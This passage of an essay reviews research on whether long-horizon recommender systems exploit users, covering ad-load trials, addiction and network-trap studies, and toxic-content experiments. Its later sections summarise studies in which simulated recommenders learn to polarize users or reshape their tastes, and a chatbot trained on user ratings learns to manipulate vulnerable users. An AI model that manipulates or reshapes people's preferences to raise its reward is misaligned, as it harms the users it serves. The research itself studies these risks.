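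Confounding is another risk. People with more free time use a service more this week and next year, so activity this week predicts activity next year even if raising this week's activity would not raise next year's. A team that knows the index can also game it. One participant in the workshop gave the example of an index based on activity after seven days, which a team could raise by sending notifications every seven days.

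Despite these problems, the predictions are often good enough to be useful. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a Netflix evaluation of 1,098 versions from 200 tests, in which predictions after 14 days agreed with outcomes after 63 days in 95% of cases. When the index supported launching a change, the later outcome agreed 79% of the time. But 63 days is only about a tenth of the length of Pandora's trial. The workshop's participants preferred to learn such indices from long experiments, but few firms have run enough of them. Even Google had so few three-month studies that Hohnhold and colleagues describe working with "extremely small data".

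A recommender can also include an estimate of the future in its reward. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, split usage over a month into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{reward}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{reward}}{\text{recommendation}}\times\frac{\text{recommendations}}{\text{session}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{month}}$$

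Suppose a shop earns 0.10 per recommendation, with 10 recommendations a session and 20 sessions a month. It earns 20 a month. A myopic system might raise earnings per recommendation to 0.12 by showing only proven sellers. If customers then have less reason to return, and sessions drop to 15 a month, the monthly total falls to 18.

Planning a month ahead takes far more data than planning a single session. Mazoure and colleagues therefore let the system plan over a few steps and add a bonus at the end, equal to the estimated value of everything that follows. In the break-even example, a returning user is worth 33.6 points a week from now, or 33.2 today. A system that plans only one step ahead but receives a bonus of 33.2 for each return will count a one-percentage-point fall in retention as a loss of 0.33 points, as the patient designer does. The bonus is hard to estimate, and at first it reflects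 how people behaved under the old recommender. The method did better than myopic alternatives on four tasks, one using private data from a real service.

Recent field tests suggest that firms can act on such estimates. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports an A/B test of podcast recommendations that used early signals to predict listening over 60 days. The service recommended recent shows as often as before, but more often chose ones that kept their listeners. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest trained its ranking to predict whether people would return to the Pins they saved. Over two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. Both services found content that people came back to, but neither tested whether a longer horizon would make the firm give up a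 profitable practice that harmed users.

PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift* reports that Google researchers have proposed ad auctions that weigh immediate revenue against users' future engagement. Such an auction protects users only when the lost engagement would outweigh the revenue.

### When the loss is too small to matter

At Pandora, the loss in listening looks small next to the gain in advertisements heard. Adding one more advertisement per hour, an increase of about 28%, eventually reduces listening by 2.1%, so people hear about 25% more advertisements in total. A designer who relied on the one-month result would have expected an increase of about 27%, so measuring the full loss barely changes the calculation.

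The extra advertisements might sell for less or work less well, and Pandora's agreement with Goli and colleagues did not allow them to publish a full comparison of costs and revenue. They report that each additional advertisement per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid subscription by 0.14 percentage points, worth about 0.7 cents a month per listener. It also raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. They think this may make a uniform increase too costly, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it does.

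A recent trial in an Android app store found a similar imbalance (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*). The researchers varied the number of advertisements above the search results from one to six, for over five million users and 66 days. Six advertisements brought in 43% more revenue per user than one, but reduced app installations by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. People searched up to 3% more, perhaps because they had trouble finding what they wanted, and a firm that counted searches as engagement would have recorded the increase as a success.

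Engagement was still declining among users who saw four or more advertisements, so the final loss may be larger. But the loss would have to grow by about another 30 percentage points before showing six advertisements earned less than showing one. The store has over 70% of its market, so dissatisfied users have few alternatives.

The store then let software choose the number of advertisements for each search, based on recent revenue and installs. Over 22 days, the software showed an average of 3.1 per search, compared with one before the research began. Revenue was about the same as with five advertisements on every search, and installs were 3% higher. This was better for users than always showing five, but probably worse than showing one. The software's reward has no term for people who stop visiting.

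### Patience with better aim

A firm can also use long experiments to learn which users to exploit. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, used a later Pandora trial that varied the amount of advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. They estimated how each kind of listener responds and worked out how to redistribute the ads. The redistribution would raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing overall advertising profits. Pandora would have to increase advertising by more than 22% to gain as many subscribers with the same rule for everyone.

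Consumer welfare would fall by 2% on average, and the loss seems to be greater for people who are willing to pay more. The designer finds it profitable to make users worse off on average even though it is not myopic. It has watched them for a year and a half and counts both kinds of revenue.

Under the break-even condition, exploitation can become profitable when the designer is able to treat users differently. Suppose an action gains 0.15 points per user but lowers one user's retention by 1 percentage point and another's by 0.2. The lower retention loses the designer 0.33 points on the first user and 0.07 on the second, or 0.40 in total, which exceeds the total gain of 0.30. A designer that has to treat both users alike will therefore exploit neither, while one that can treat them differently will exploit only the second, for a profit of 0.08 points.

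### Nine years without advertisements

In the longest experiment of this kind, Facebook has shown no ads in the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues compared how much these people and other users value the service (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). They offered each of 53,083 people in 13 countries a random amount between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, though only a small random sample of those who accepted could get the money.

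The median user without advertisements wanted $31.95, and the median user with them wanted $31.04. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with advertisements causing anything from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. Users with advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but that does not necessarily mean they benefited less.

The uncertainty is larger within single countries. Slides by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the American medians as $52.90 and $48.53, and the true loss from advertisements in the United States could be as much as about $13. The survey also reached only people who still used Facebook, and several of the researchers worked for its parent company, Meta. But among those surveyed, users with advertisements had been on Facebook slightly longer than those without, which would be surprising if advertisements had driven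 many people away.

Perhaps advertisements do little harm on balance because some of them are useful. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang in which people used a search engine more when its advertising was more prominent. The experiment ran for five months in 2017 and is described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*. If Facebook's advertisements are similar, the company was not exploiting its users by showing them, so we can't learn from this case whether a long horizon would deter it from exploiting them.

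The loss to users could also be as high as $3 a month, nearly as much as the $3.18 that Facebook earned per user per month worldwide in early 2022. Even if the loss were that large, the company saw little sign in nine years of data that advertisements make people leave, so a designer that cares only about future revenue would have had no reason to show fewer of them.

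## Do users leave when a platform harms them?

A designer's patience gives it a reason to avoid harming users only if harm makes them less likely to return. If harm doesn't change retention, even the most patient designer has no reason to hold back under the break-even condition. If harm raises retention, more patient designers gain more from it.

Consider again the user who yields 1 point a week and has a 98% chance of returning. Suppose a compulsive new feature would make this user worse off but permanently raise that chance to 99%. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the user's value to the designer rises from 33.6 points to 50.3. With a factor of 0.90, it rises from 8.5 to 9.2, and for a myopic designer it doesn't rise at all. If the feature costs 1 point per user to build, only the most patient of these designers will build it.

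### Habits that people foresee

The standard economic account of addiction comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They assume that past use of a good builds up a stock, *S*, which fades at a rate δ. If *c* is current use, the stock changes at the rate

$$\dot S=c-\delta S$$

With a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past use makes the same amount of use less satisfying, which Becker and Murphy call tolerance. It also makes additional use more valuable, so using more today leads to using more tomorrow, which they call reinforcement. A person can therefore spend increasing amounts of time on a service while getting less out of it.

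By their definition, someone is potentially addicted if an increase in current use increases future use. In their model, this happens when

$$(\sigma+2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS}>-\alpha_{SS}$$

Here σ is how steeply the person discounts the future, $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much a larger stock adds to the value of further use, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ is how quickly each addition to the stock becomes more harmful. The left side is larger for impatient people, so they are more prone to harmful addictions. But people in the model make no mistakes, because they know how today's use will affect them later and take that effect into account when they choose how much to use.

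A strong habit can make similar people's app use diverge widely. Suppose that 10% of the stock fades each day, and that someone with a stock of *S* minutes uses an app for 0.15*S* − 30 minutes a day. At a stock of 600, they use it for 60 minutes, which replaces what fades, so their use stays constant. Someone who starts at 63 minutes a day will reach 116 after 60 days, while someone who starts at 57 will drop to 4. Only a person who discounts the future very heavily would follow such a steep rule. Still, a small push from a platform at the right moment could bring months of extra use, all of which a patient designer would count.

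People who foresee all this have some protection, because they can refuse to start.

### How addictive a firm will make its platform

In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) work out how much this protection is worth. As in the two-selves model, the user is far-sighted when deciding whether to join and more impulsive when deciding how much time to spend. Making the platform more addictive lowers the value of joining but raises the value of each extra minute on it.

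In their numerical example, a user who spends time *a* on a platform with addictiveness *h* gets a benefit of $1-e^{-(a-h)}$ and gives up 0.5*a* that they could have gained by doing something else. After joining, the user does best by spending *h* + 0.69, for a net benefit of 0.153 − 0.5*h*. If the platform isn't addictive, the user spends 0.69 units of time and gains 0.153. But the firm earns more the longer the user stays, so a monopolist raises *h* to 0.307, above which the user would lose by joining and so would stay away. At that level, the user spends 1 unit of time, 44% more than on the non-addictive platform, and gains nothing.

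Whether a rival platform helps users depends on how much time they have. When users have plenty, competing firms may have to offer more than a monopolist would. If a user has only 0.6 units of time, a monopolist gets all of it without making the platform addictive, and the user gains 0.151. Two firms must compete for that time, so each raises its addictiveness to about 0.07, and the user's gain falls to 0.112. Ichihashi and Kim also find that firms would choose zero addictiveness if they earned only a fixed price for access, because they would no longer profit from users' time.

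Like the two-selves model, this one assumes that people foresee how they will behave once they have joined.

### An experiment on digital addiction

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that measured habit and self-control separately. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

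To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less. If habits work the same way when use increases, a feature that adds 10 minutes a day would still be adding about 2 minutes a day six weeks after the firm removed it.

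To measure self-control problems, the researchers let a random group set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Someone who always used the apps as planned wouldn't need such limits, but 89% of the group set them without being paid to. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. They estimate that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. These problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

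The 31% figure depends on the model. Simply offering people limits would probably have a smaller effect than it did in the experiment, where the researchers guided participants through setting them. The sample was not representative, although the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to match the American population. The experiment took place before short videos became so popular and didn't test how much of the overuse the platforms' designs had caused.

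People who overuse a platform still have good reason to stay if they gain more from the rest of their use than they lose from overuse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of the yearly benefit from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People in this position want to use the service less, but a firm that earns money from attention has little reason to help them do that.

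People also do not fully foresee the problem. In their original paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) report evidence that people pay too little attention to habit formation and are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Some will therefore join services they would avoid if they knew how much they would use them.

### Staying because everyone else does

Platforms can also keep unhappy users without addicting them. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, writes that platforms "just need to make leaving worse than staying". Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate an app for four weeks, and how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all participating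 students at their university deactivate it together. Some choices could have real financial consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

| Four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | requires $55 | requires $47 |
| User leaves, and some others probably do too | requires $39 | requires $37 |
| All participants leave, valued by users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
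| All participants leave, valued by users and non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The threat of leaving does little to restrain TikTok here. If a student's well-being on a campus without TikTok is set at $0, the average user is at −$24 with the app and would be at −$79 as the only person without it. TikTok could therefore make the service another $54 worse for this user without losing them.

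A harmful feature can make leaving harder. Suppose the app starts publicizing what everyone's friends are doing, which makes users $5 worse off and people without the app $10 worse off. The user falls to −$29 and a lone leaver to −$89, so leaving now costs $60 instead of $55. Among students who used an app they wished they could remove from their whole network, fear of missing out was the most common reason for using it. It was the main reason for 76% of the Instagram users in this group and 40% of the TikTok users.

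*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) finds that both apps benefit students by the standard measure, the price each student puts on access, but harm them once the effect on non-users is included. The standard measure misses this effect because each student sets a price taking everyone else's use as given. Economists' usual inference that people benefit from what they choose to use therefore fails here.

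The size of the trap is uncertain. Judging by their willingness to pay, 60% of TikTok users would be better off if their campus gave up the app, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Students may also feel more pressure than older people to be on the same apps as their friends. But only 5% preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social component, so they weren't just expressing a general dislike of phones.

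Competitors have trouble freeing users from such a trap. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they alone deactivated it. But a network that is hard to leave by oneself can empty quickly, because each departure makes the next one easier. The payment students required to leave TikTok fell from $55 to $39 when they knew that others might be leaving too. A patient designer therefore has some reason to fear a mass departure, even if individual users rarely leave.

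### Harm that nobody traces to the service

People who don't use a platform can't leave it when it harms them. Among the students without TikTok, 83% would pay something to have others on campus deactivate it, and 56% of those without Instagram would do the same for that app. Harm can also reach people with no connection to the service. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links online hate speech to violence against minorities.

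Users may not notice a small or gradual effect. In an earlier experiment by Allcott and others, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports larger trials before the 2020 American election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University. One group deactivated for six weeks and a control group for one, so that both went through the process of deactivating. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

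An effect this small is nearly impossible for one person to detect. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the six-week Facebook group would feel better than a random member of the control group about 51.7% of the time. The effect may be larger for some people. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook result and women under 25 for the Instagram one.

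Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues found that people can also fail to notice a larger effect. They followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments from some of them for six weeks. Hiding this content raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, so the researchers suspect that the filter cut people off from what their friends and political allies were discussing.

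Yet people with the filter were no more likely than others to report that their experience had changed or to drop out of the study. A platform that introduced such a filter with good intentions could harm its users without hearing any complaints.

A feed can also change what people believe without changing their behavior. In the feed experiment described by Northwestern University, run on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 election, the engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. People shown this ranking came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't significantly change, so a firm that judged the ranking by those actions would have missed the effect.

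### When researchers cleaned up the feed

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding toxic posts reduced use, the opposite of what we would expect if those posts drove people away. The experiment included 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text from some of them, removing about 7% of what they would have seen. These users spent 9% less time on Facebook, saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter, and spent 22% more time on other sites, such as Reddit.

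A second experiment, with 4,120 people, suggests why. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones, but they didn't want more for posts that merely contained swearing. Hateful posts may therefore attract attention from people who would rather not have seen them.

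Six weeks may be too short to find out whether toxic posts drive people away. Facebook's two-year test of looser quality rules, in which the early gain turned into a loss, is the clearest sign that low quality can eventually reduce activity on a platform. However, the test concerned clickbait and pages full of advertisements more than hostility.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test of better content in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, such as promoting posts that might appeal to both Democrats and Republicans or adding reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations.

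The result for X suggests that a platform's feed can be more divisive than it needs to be to keep users engaged. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the alternatives a respite. Stray says that the researchers don't know the reason. Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives overall, and their well-being didn't detectably change, so the extra time they spent on X isn't good evidence that they were happier. In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, people with the less toxic ranking enjoyed the platform more after the election than those with the engagement ranking.

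The extension worked only on desktop computers, and creators had no reason to adapt to a ranking that few people saw. The effects might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone.

### Why a platform might suggest a break

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, argue that a platform can lose engagement by pushing people too hard. They borrow equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Good recommendations make a user return more often, but frequent use depletes the user's interest, which recovers only with rest. If the platform answers a share *p* of the user's requests by suggesting a break, the user's long-run rate of requests is

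$$\lambda^*(p)=\frac{K}{1-p}\left(1-\frac{1}{R(1-p)}\right)$$

as long as this is positive. *K* is how fast interest recovers relative to how much each item depletes it. *R* is how strongly recommendations draw the user back relative to how fast the habit fades without them. Breaks increase the rate only if *R* is greater than 2, and the best share of breaks is then 1 − 2/*R*.

A user with *K* = 8 requests a day and *R* = 4 makes 6 requests a day without breaks, and 8 if the platform suggests a break half the time. In simulations that combined real film ratings with invented behavior over time, Saig and Rosenfeld's method raised long-term engagement by about 6% compared with never suggesting breaks.

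This gives a patient designer a selfish reason for restraint, but the reason is weaker than it looks because the formula counts every request, even those the platform answers with a break. In the example, the user makes 8 requests but sees only 4 items, down from 6. The breaks would benefit a firm that values frequent visits but hurt one that earns money from each item it shows. The model also has no separate measure of well-being, and users with an *R* below 2 get no breaks even if they would like some.

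### Where leaving is a credible threat

Users are most likely to leave over a harm like excessive advertising on a music service. Pandora's listeners could hear the interruptions, and they could switch services without persuading their friends to switch too. Irrelevant recommendations and clickbait can also drive users away, though people may take months to react.

The threat of leaving is weaker against compulsive design. It becomes credible only when using the service seems worse than not using it at all, and people who underestimate their own habits may not realize when this happens. On a social network, it may require many people to leave together. Small changes in users' mood or hostility towards political opponents give them little reason to leave, because they probably won't notice the changes or blame the feed for them. The threat doesn't help prevent harm to non-users unless users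 care enough to leave on their behalf.

Advertisers could in principle leave on users' behalf, since they fund the platform and don't want their brands next to hateful posts. Many voiced this concern after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, the average price of a thousand advertisement views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 by 2024.

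## Does a longer horizon teach a recommender to change its users?

The threat of leaving protects users only while they dislike what a platform does to them. If a recommender changes their tastes so that they enjoy its feed, they have no reason to leave. Such a change usually takes several visits and loses some engagement in the meantime, so a myopic system has little incentive to cause it. A system with a long horizon is also rewarded for the engagement that comes afterwards, which gives it an incentive to make users easier to please or predict. It might do this through habit and addiction, but a feed might also change people's interests or political opinions without making them feel compelled to use it.

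### When changing someone's tastes pays

Suppose a video service offers documentaries and clips about celebrity feuds. On each visit, a documentary brings 5 points of engagement and a clip brings 2. After three visits with clips, however, the user knows the characters and wants to see what happens next, so each later clip brings 8 points. If γ is the discount factor per visit, showing documentaries forever is worth 5/(1 − γ). Showing clips forever is worth

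$$2(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)+\frac{8\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2+6\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}$$

The clips are worth more when γ³ is greater than 0.5, which means a discount factor γ above about 0.79. A less patient designer, whose discount factor is below that, shows documentaries instead.

More generally, suppose the change takes *n* visits, loses *c* points per visit while it is under way and gains *g* points per visit afterwards. It pays when

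$$\gamma^n>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

In the example, *c* and *g* are both 3. A designer with a discount factor of 0.9 would make the change if it took up to 6 visits. At 0.99 the limit is 68 visits, and at 0.999 it is 692. More patient designers can therefore benefit from slower changes, which users are less likely to notice.

The risk of losing users still matters while their tastes are changing. If each of the first three clips has a 10% chance of driving the user away for good, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.79 to about 0.93. But the risk ends once the user's tastes have changed, and a designer with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept that risk.

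It is hard to say whether this is exploitation, which by definition leaves the user worse off. Every clip is 3 points worse than a documentary when judged by the tastes the user started with, but better than anything they watched before when judged by the tastes they end up with.

### Users who are easier to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing the people it has to predict. Suppose its predictions are 90% accurate for half its users and 60% accurate for the other half, for an average of 75%. If enough of the second group leaves that it makes up only a tenth of the audience, the average rises to 87% even though the predictions haven't improved.

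A myopic system could benefit from a change in its users but would not learn to cause it, because its training never connects a recommendation with its later effect on the audience. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive. They asked whether a different training method could reveal it, even if the designers kept the same measure of success.

They first tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of zero, the program should defect every time, and under ordinary training it nearly always did.

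The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though each was still learning only from its immediate reward. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have a better score at the time of selection, so selection favored copies that gave up points now for points later.

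Even without this selection, a standard learning method called Q-learning sometimes failed the test. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, the program cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperating after it had just cooperated, when the reward was 0, and defecting after it had just defected, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked at least as good, even though defecting gives a reward 0.5 higher in any given round.

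Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people visit less often if the top article doesn't interest them. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training, and it changed users' interests and the make-up of the audience faster. The audience typically ended up with only one type of user. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate systems with ordinary training. The simulation can show that the training method matters, but not how much real audiences change, because the researchers built the users' responses into it.

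Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test many versions of a recommender and keep the ones with the best results. If a version scores well partly because users who were hard to predict stopped visiting, the company may keep it without anyone intending that outcome.

A possible remedy is to rotate the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it has made. This worked well in the game but not in the simulated news recommender.

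### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a system that learns to change people's opinions to get more clicks. They draw a causal diagram with arrows from each recommendation to the user's opinions, from those opinions to later clicks, and from the clicks to the system's reward. This path means the system can increase its reward by changing opinions. They define the system as exploiting this possibility if it ever recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

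Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users who each received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but they greatly simplified it.

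The horizon matters here if, for example, each right-wing post raises this user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth. With 20 recommendations left, showing only left-wing posts brings 8 clicks on average, while showing five right-wing posts and then 15 left-wing ones brings about 10.2. With eight recommendations left, showing even one right-wing post loses more clicks than it gains.

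The trained system developed such a strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it also used the strategy on types of user absent from its training. It showed centrists what they already liked because it couldn't change their preferences in a useful way.

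A much simpler recommender performed about as well. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had the best record. A firm in this position could therefore give up the polarizing strategy and lose very little. Kasirzadeh and Evans still find the result worrying, because repeated training kept leading to the polarizing strategy when a harmless one was available. Their simulation had only five kinds of user in training and three sources of content, so it shows that a system can learn to polarize users, but not that any commercial system has done so.

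### Putting a price on changes in taste

A designer could try to predict how a recommender will change its users and penalize those changes in the recommender's objective. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in another simulation. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the available content could satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them.

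The researchers compared myopic and long-horizon systems, with and without a penalty. They valued the items users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations represented having no recommender.

| System | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
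|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement and moved people furthest from their original tastes. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by those original tastes. The myopic system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly.

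With the penalty, the long-horizon system was the best of the four by both of the other measures. Planning further ahead helped it avoid changing users once its objective penalized doing so. The danger therefore comes from combining a long horizon with an objective that places no value on what users come to want. But the penalty also lowered the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, which an advertising-funded firm would be reluctant to accept.

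A real firm can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. When they used this model to train and assess the long-horizon systems, it correctly ranked the system with the penalty above the one without. But for the system without the penalty, it estimated the total of the three scores at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A firm that relied on such a model might underestimate the damage.

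Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would do better by changing users' tastes, and they note that real settings may differ. Real people also change for reasons the simulation leaves out, such as new beliefs about the world.

### Whose judgment counts when tastes change?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what it means for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences depend on its actions. They model a person as having several possible reward functions, each of which gives a value to every action. The system's actions can switch the person from one reward function to another.

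In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob values being shown one at −100 and not being shown one at 10. After a single exposure, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values these at 100 and −100 instead. Over two periods, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three periods, leaving him alone scores 30 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 100. With an unlimited horizon, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher if the discount factor is above 0.55.

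The calculation scores each recommendation by the tastes Bob has when he receives it. Recommenders that maximize long-term engagement do the same, though nobody decided that they should, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. With his original tastes, Bob objects to the whole plan, but the calculation uses those tastes only in the first period.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't change back. If the best average reward per period is higher after the change than without it, changing the person is optimal once the horizon is long enough, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time initial loss.

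A longer horizon doesn't always make matters worse, however. It affects the incentive to influence people in three ways:

1. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps.
2. It leaves more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the initial loss.
3. It reveals long-term losses, such as the trust that a service loses by showing clickbait.

A myopic system will choose clickbait if clickbait gets more clicks today, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn to build up compulsive use over many sessions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that no horizon is certain to remove every incentive to influence users.

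### How a greedy system can acquire a long horizon

A designer who wanted to avoid these problems might make a system choose greedily, picking whichever item has the highest predicted score without planning any further steps. But if the score is a prediction of something long-term, such as watch time over a whole session, this may not keep the system myopic. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe what happens when a firm retrains such a system repeatedly:

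1. A model predicts the long-term result of showing each item to each user.
2. The recommender shows the item with the highest prediction.
3. The firm records the long-term results and retrains the model on them.
4. The recommender uses the new predictions, and the cycle repeats.

This is in effect policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method for finding the best long-term strategy. Retraining measures how well the current strategy works from each situation onwards. Choosing the recommendation with the highest prediction then improves the strategy, and the next round of data reflects the improvement. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges to the same strategy that direct planning over the long horizon would find.

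The documentaries and feud clips show how this works. Suppose the service predicts all future engagement with a discount factor of 0.9. At first it gives everyone what they currently prefer, so only people whose tastes have already changed get clips. Some others see clips by chance, which provides data on what happens next, and watching a documentary doesn't undo the effect of earlier clips. For a user whose tastes have not changed, a future of documentaries is worth 50 points. The predicted value of showing a clip depends on how many more the user needs to see before their tastes change:

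| Retraining | One more clip | Two more clips | Three more clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74 | 47 | 47 |
| Second | 74 | 68.6 | 47 |
| Third | 74 | 68.6 | 63.7 |

After the first retraining, the service shows clips to people who need only one more. People who need two are now worth more to the service, because once they have seen one clip, it will show them the other on their next visit. The second retraining therefore raises the prediction for them above 50. After the third, new users get clips as well. The software never plans a sequence of recommendations, but it ends up with the strategy that long-term planning would have produced.

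Outsiders therefore can't infer a system's effective horizon from the discount factor in its code. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that the effective horizon of a regularly retrained system is the longest period covered by any metric it optimizes. By this standard, Pinterest's two systems with discount factors of zero are close to myopic, since they are rewarded for immediate responses. The podcast service that predicted listening over 60 days has a horizon of about two months, however simple its method for picking each show.

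The argument depends on accurate predictions, which are hard to make for long-term results, and on users and content staying similar from one retraining to the next. Real platforms also filter and reorder items after scoring them, which may weaken the effect. Nobody has yet measured how much these complications matter.

### Language models that pick out vulnerable users

More recent experiments with language models suggest that a system can learn to manipulate people even over a very short horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings, so these results also come from a simulation.

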